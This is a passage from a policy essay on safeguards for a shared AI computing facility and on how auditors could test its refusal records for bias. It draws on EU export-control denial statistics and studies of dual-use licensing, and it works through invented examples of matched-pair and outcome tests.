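All these safeguards apply inside the facility, so they would do little for the university if the company could train a better model on its own machines without review. The same hazard rules should therefore apply to private computing, just as China could defend its rare-earth quotas as conservation only if it also restricted its own industry.

Belfield describes a proposal for checking for undeclared training runs without revealing a chip's work to the auditor. The auditor would send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. Counters inside the chips would give better evidence, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them fully and four more years to spread them widely enough. Until then, equal rules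 would depend on company reports and site visits.

Powerful states may refuse a limit that applies equally to them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts five states from its central ban, and the American rule of November 2026 makes an exception for American companies. A country with most of the world's AI computing has the most to lose from an equal limit, but it could also benefit, because other states are unlikely to accept a limit for long if it binds only them.

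A matching clause might be easier to accept. It would require the facility to let applicants train, under monitoring, any kind of model that a member lets its own companies train privately. Nobody would have to search a company's data centre to learn what it had trained, because its product is on sale. A government that honestly thought the model too dangerous could forbid it to everyone, though its own company would lose income. If the government let the company continue, dangerous abilities would spread to more users, though under supervision.

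The clause would miss secret military models and any model a company trained but never released. A government could also argue that its company is more trustworthy than a foreign university. That may be true, but the government should then publish its conditions for trust and accept anyone who meets them.

| Safeguard | Main cost | Does it survive the objections? |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria tied to named harms | Slower rule-making and some help to evaders | Yes, if test questions stay secret |
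| Same rules for private computing | Incumbents' income and privacy | Only if the strongest members agree, with the matching clause as a fallback |
| Separate hazard review and allocation | A second office | Yes, if waiting times are public |
| Recusal | Fewer experts who can vote | Yes, if conflicted experts can still give evidence |
| Hidden identity | Editing files, and the loss of useful context | For routine jobs, but rarely in small fields |
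| Written reasons | About a day for each refusal | Yes, in full and public versions |
| Narrower or monitored run first | Monitors' time and the applicant's privacy | Yes, if incumbents face the same conditions |
| Deadlines | More reviewers | Yes, but a late decision should release only the narrower run |
| Expiry of rules | Repeated testing and the risk of neglect | Yes, with renewal by a large majority |
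| Replacement capacity | About 2% of the machines | Yes, if it includes software and engineers |

A facility that can afford only a few of these safeguards should start with published criteria, written reasons and recusal, which are cheap and need no new technology. Small states should settle the question of private computing before they give up the right to build large clusters, because they would have much less bargaining power afterwards.

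## Testing denial records for bias

Written reasons and published waiting times would give a facility a record of decisions that outsiders could count. Defenders of export controls already count refusals. In a reply to the Chinese-sponsored UN resolution on peaceful uses, Reitmann wrote that denied exports made up only 0.03% of EU member states' exports in 2020. He argued that this figure easily disproves the supposed conflict between export controls and development. The figure is accurate but isn't enough to prove his claim.

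### Where the 0.03% comes from

According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2022), national authorities issued 559 denials in 2020. Controlled dual-use exports that went through the licensing system were worth €38.4 billion, or 2.3% of all EU exports to the rest of the world. The denials were worth roughly €540 million, about 1.4% of those controlled exports. They equalled 0.03% of all exports, a total that includes goods such as cars and wine that need no licence.

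The refusal rate depends heavily on the denominator. Agence Europe's *Commission considers that investment screening and export controls play an important role* (2022) reports about 550 refusals out of some 40,000 applications, or 1.4%, the same rate as by value. That total seems to include notifications under general authorisations, which let a company ship certain goods to approved countries without a decision on each sale. Officials issued about 19,400 individual licences, so they refused roughly 2.8% of the sales they decided one by one. For cyber-surveillance equipment, such as devices that intercept phone calls, the Commission reported 39 licences and 32 denials.

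| Refusals in 2020 as a share of | Rate |
|---|---|
| The value of all EU exports to the rest of the world | 0.03% |
| The value of controlled dual-use exports | 1.4% |
| The number of applications | 1.4% |
| Individual licences issued or refused | 2.8% |
| Cyber-surveillance licences issued or refused | 45% |

Measuring denials as a share of all exports also hides changes in licensing. According to the European Commission (2025), denials rose from 568 in 2021 to 831 in 2022, but their share only moved from about 0.01% to about 0.03%. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) gives 487 denials for 2024, worth €0.2 billion, and the share was 0.01% again. Two-thirds of the transactions in 2024 used EU general authorisations, nearly all of them for ten friendly countries such as Canada, Japan and the United States.

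The count covers only formal refusals, whatever denominator is used. A company that expects a refusal may not apply. Early and Peterson write in *The Enforcement of U.S. Economic Sanctions and Global De-risking Behavior* that companies frequently go further than American sanctions require, and argue that American penalties are part of the reason. When a company turns down a sale out of such caution, the licensing office never receives an application.

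The European Commission also notes that companies cancel some applications and that officials do not finish others within the year. In its 2020 figures, nearly €7 billion of applications were neither refused nor listed as authorised. Much of this may have gone out under general authorisations, but the published totals do not show how much reflects buyers who gave up waiting. Neither Commission report gives processing times, so the reports do not show the effect of delays either.

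The published totals also don't show which countries the refusals affected. The UN resolution is about developing countries, and an average dominated by trade with China, the United States and other large markets is little evidence of how Pakistan is treated. The harm from one refusal can also far exceed the value of the blocked sale. The Soviet rocket contract with India was worth about $128 million, less than 0.01% of the EU's exports in 2020, yet losing the technology helped to delay India's launcher by years. Reitmann's figure shows that controls leave most European trade alone, but not whether the refusals were fair.

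### Studies of what governments license

Some political scientists have asked whether exports of dual-use goods follow security or commercial interests. Fuhrmann (2008), in *Exporting Mass Destruction*, examined licensed American dual-use exports to 128 countries between 1991 and 2001. He expected a government to promote sales to countries that shared security guarantees with it and to restrict sales to countries that threatened it. Democracies received more, but countries that had or sought weapons of mass destruction did not necessarily receive less. This counts against the view that licensing depends only on how dangerous the buyer is.

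This does not prove that officials ignored the danger, because exports depend on what buyers ask for as well as on what officials allow. Suppose a country with a weapons programme applies for 200 shipments and officials refuse half, while a harmless country applies for 100 and officials refuse 10. The first country receives 100 shipments and the second 90, although officials were five times as likely to refuse the first country's applications. A weapons programme needs a lot of dual-use equipment, so this distortion is quite likely.

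Pryor (2016), in *Beyond Economics and Security*, compared American, British and Japanese exports to China from 1998 to 2015 in five groups of goods: encryption, navigation, thermal imaging, chemicals and telescopic rifle sights. The United States and Japan, which regarded China as a military threat, sold less of the goods with the greatest military use, while Britain, which did not, sold relatively more. Neither a country's dependence on exports nor the size of the industry had a clear effect.

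The evidence is thin, as Pryor acknowledges. Of 486 possible observations of exports to China, 97 are missing, and the analysis relies on plotted trends instead of a statistical model that separates the causes. Customs categories also match control lists badly. Pryor estimates that only about 20% of the goods in one encryption category needed a licence, so licensing officers may never have reviewed much of the measured trade.

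Pryor's economic hypotheses also differ from the charge of disguised protectionism. They predict that a country with a strong commercial interest will export more, because it wants the sales. Foreclosure predicts that it will export less to buyers who could become competitors. Finding no sign of the first effect therefore doesn't show whether the second exists. A proper test would check whether buyers whose industries compete with the seller's get less than buyers who pose similar risks but have no competing industry.

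Later work supports the view that security and alliances affect this trade. *Alliances, state preferences, and trade networks* (Zeng and Peterson, 2025) models exports of controlled dual-use goods from 1997 to 2015. It finds that America's allies exported more of these goods than other countries, except to buyers under American sanctions, to whom they exported no more than anyone else. *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict* (Alekseev and Lin, 2025) finds that regulation of dual-use goods and trade in them both respond to changes in the security environment. Both results are evidence against the idea that the controls serve only commercial interests. But a government can tighten its controls because of a real threat and still let a favoured company, like the bootleggers in Yandle's theory, influence which goods it adds to the list.

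Licensing files allow a closer comparison when two departments review the same application. In 1989 GAO looked at 10,380 American licensing actions completed over about a year and found that the Commerce and Defense departments agreed on 90% of them. In 71 cases Commerce refused a sale that Defense had approved, citing the risk of diversion or the Energy Department's worries about nuclear uses. Those reasons may well have been sound, but an auditor looking for commercial motives should start with these 71 files, because a protectionist trade ministry would also refuse sales that the military would allow.

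### An invented facility and its refusals

Unlike most of these researchers, an auditor of a shared computing facility would have both the applications and the results. In an invented example, incumbents and challengers (newcomers) each submit 200 jobs in one year, and reviewers refuse 20 of the incumbents' jobs and 45 of the challengers'.

| | Incumbents: refused / submitted | Rate | Challengers: refused / submitted | Rate |
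|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-hazard jobs | 8 / 160 | 5% | 3 / 60 | 5% |
| High-hazard jobs | 12 / 40 | 30% | 42 / 140 | 30% |
| All jobs | 20 / 200 | 10% | 45 / 200 | 22.5% |

Within each hazard class, reviewers refuse challengers and incumbents at the same rate. Challengers are refused more than twice as often overall only because 70% of their jobs are high-hazard, against 20% of the incumbents'. If the challengers had submitted the incumbents' mix of jobs, reviewers would have refused 5% of the 160 lower-hazard jobs and 30% of the 40 high-hazard jobs, a total of 20, the same as for the incumbents.

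Equal refusal rates within each hazard class clear the reviewers only if the classes are right, and favouritism can affect classification too. Suppose staff label 40 of the challengers' jobs high-hazard but would have labelled the same jobs low-hazard if an incumbent had submitted them. Reviewers then refuse 12 of the 40, at the 30% rate for high-hazard jobs, instead of two, at the 5% rate for low-hazard jobs. The biased labels cause ten extra refusals, but the table still shows equal rates in each class, so an auditor who adjusts for hazard will miss the bias.

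One check is to have outside experts reclassify the jobs in a sample of files, with names and original labels removed. If the experts lower the hazard class far more often for challengers, the original labels are suspect. But the experts could share the staff's prejudices.

Denial records can also leave out applicants who gave up before a decision. Suppose staff had quietly told another 30 challengers that their jobs would probably fail, and all 30 withdrew. Counting them as refusals would raise the challengers' refusal rate from 22.5% to about 33% (75 of 230). A facility should therefore publish withdrawals and conditional approvals along with refusals, broken down by hazard class and type of applicant.

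### Submitting the same job under two names

Researchers studying hiring discrimination have long sent employers matching job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. An auditor could test a computing facility the same way by submitting one technical file twice, once under an incumbent's name and once under a challenger's. The auditor would not have to judge how dangerous the computing job is, because the danger is the same in both files.

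Suppose, again as an invented example, that the auditor submits 40 such pairs. Reviewers treat both files alike in 30 pairs, refuse only the file with the challenger's name in nine, and refuse only the file with the incumbent's name in one. The 30 pairs treated alike don't show which name does better, so the test uses only the other ten.

If names made no difference, each of those ten pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Ten tosses have 1,024 equally likely outcomes. In one of them, every refusal goes against the challenger, and in ten, nine go against the challenger and one against the incumbent. Counting the equally lopsided results in the other direction gives 22 outcomes. The exact two-sided probability is therefore about 2%, so chance is a poor explanation. Had the split been eight to two, the probability would have been about 11%, and the auditor would have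 had little more than a suspicion.

A 2% result still needs care if the auditor runs many tests. If he tests ten groups of challengers and the reviewers are fair to all of them, the chance that at least one group produces a result this lopsided can be as high as one in five. He should decide beforehand which comparisons matter and repeat any test that suggests bias.

Low-hazard test jobs may produce too few refusals to reveal bias. With 40 pairs and a 5% refusal rate, reviewers would refuse about two files under each name, but at least six split pairs, all going the same way, are needed to bring the probability of such a split arising by chance below 5%. Borderline jobs make better tests because they produce more disagreement. But reviewers have the most discretion over these jobs, so a bias found there probably overstates the bias in ordinary ones.

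An applicant's name also gives the reviewer legitimate information. An incumbent may have years of clean inspections, while a newly invented company has none. To test for favouritism instead of caution, the auditor should match applicants with similar safety records, which requires real companies willing to lend their names. The office that checks identities would have to know about the test, but the reviewers must not. The two files should go to different reviewers, chosen at random, in random order. Anyone who saw both files would notice the test, and in a small field reviewers might notice it anyway.

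Forty pairs require 80 extra reviews. In a facility that handles 400 applications a year, that is a fifth more work for experts who are already scarce. But the auditor can withdraw approved jobs before they run, so the test uses hardly any computing time.

### Checking whether the refused jobs were dangerous

A matched test shows whether the name changed the decision. An outcome test compares how often the decisions turned out to be right for each group. If 40% of the challengers' refused jobs would have proved dangerous, against 60% of the incumbents', reviewers may have refused challengers on weaker grounds.

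The method works well for decisions like police searches, because a search reveals whether the person was carrying anything illegal. A refused computing job or export never goes ahead, so nobody sees what it would have been used for. Later events occasionally show the answer, as when India built its own hydrogen engine and used it to launch satellites, but such cases are too rare to calculate a rate from.

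The facility could obtain the missing outcomes by running some of the refused jobs in isolation, under close monitoring. Some would be too dangerous to run, and leaving them out would make the remaining refusals look needlessly strict. Suppose the facility could test every refused job in the invented record, and found that 12 of the incumbents' 20 and 18 of the challengers' 45 were dangerous (the 60% and 40% above). A gap that wide would appear by chance about one time in seven, so even a complete set of outcomes would not settle whether the refusals were biased.

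Comparing the average danger of refused jobs can also mislead. Imagine that reviewers favour incumbents by refusing their jobs only if they put the chance of serious harm above 50%, but refusing challengers' jobs if they put it above 20%. Suppose 30 of the 45 refused challengers' jobs have a 90% chance of harm and the other 15 have a 25% chance, for an average of about 68%. If the incumbents' refused jobs all have a 55% chance, the outcome test will suggest that reviewers were harder on the incumbents. The average hides the 15 jobs refused only because of the stricter standard. To find them, the auditor would have to compare the least dangerous jobs that reviewers refused in each group.

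Refusing a job can be right even if the job would have done no harm. For example, it could be sensible to refuse a job with a 1% chance of helping someone make a nerve agent, even though 99 of 100 such jobs would be harmless.

The auditor could look at approved jobs instead, since those do run. If reviewers held challengers to a stricter standard, the challengers' approved jobs should cause fewer incidents. But incidents should be rare. Suppose one in 200 of the incumbents' approved jobs causes an incident, and the rate for challengers is half that. The auditor would need about 9,400 approved jobs from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The invented facility approves 155 challengers' jobs a year, so collecting enough of them would take about 60 years.

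A real facility might handle more jobs than this, but few large ones. Running 10,000 chips continuously, it could complete about 6,300 runs a year the size of the university's leishmaniasis model, but only about 315 at the draft agreement's upper limit of 10^24 operations. Incumbents would have the most reason to worry about those large runs, only some of which would be high-hazard.

With so few cases, equal refusal rates are weak evidence of fairness. In the invented record, reviewers refused 12 of the incumbents' 40 high-hazard jobs. A true rate anywhere between about 18% and 45% could have produced that result, so there could be substantial bias even though both groups' recorded rates are 30%. Pooling several years of data would narrow the range if the hazard rules stayed the same, but under the safeguards discussed earlier they would be revised every couple of years. Until enough comparable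 cases build up, an auditor will probably learn more by reading the 12 refused incumbent files alongside the challengers' 42 and checking whether reviewers accepted an explanation from one group that they rejected from the other.
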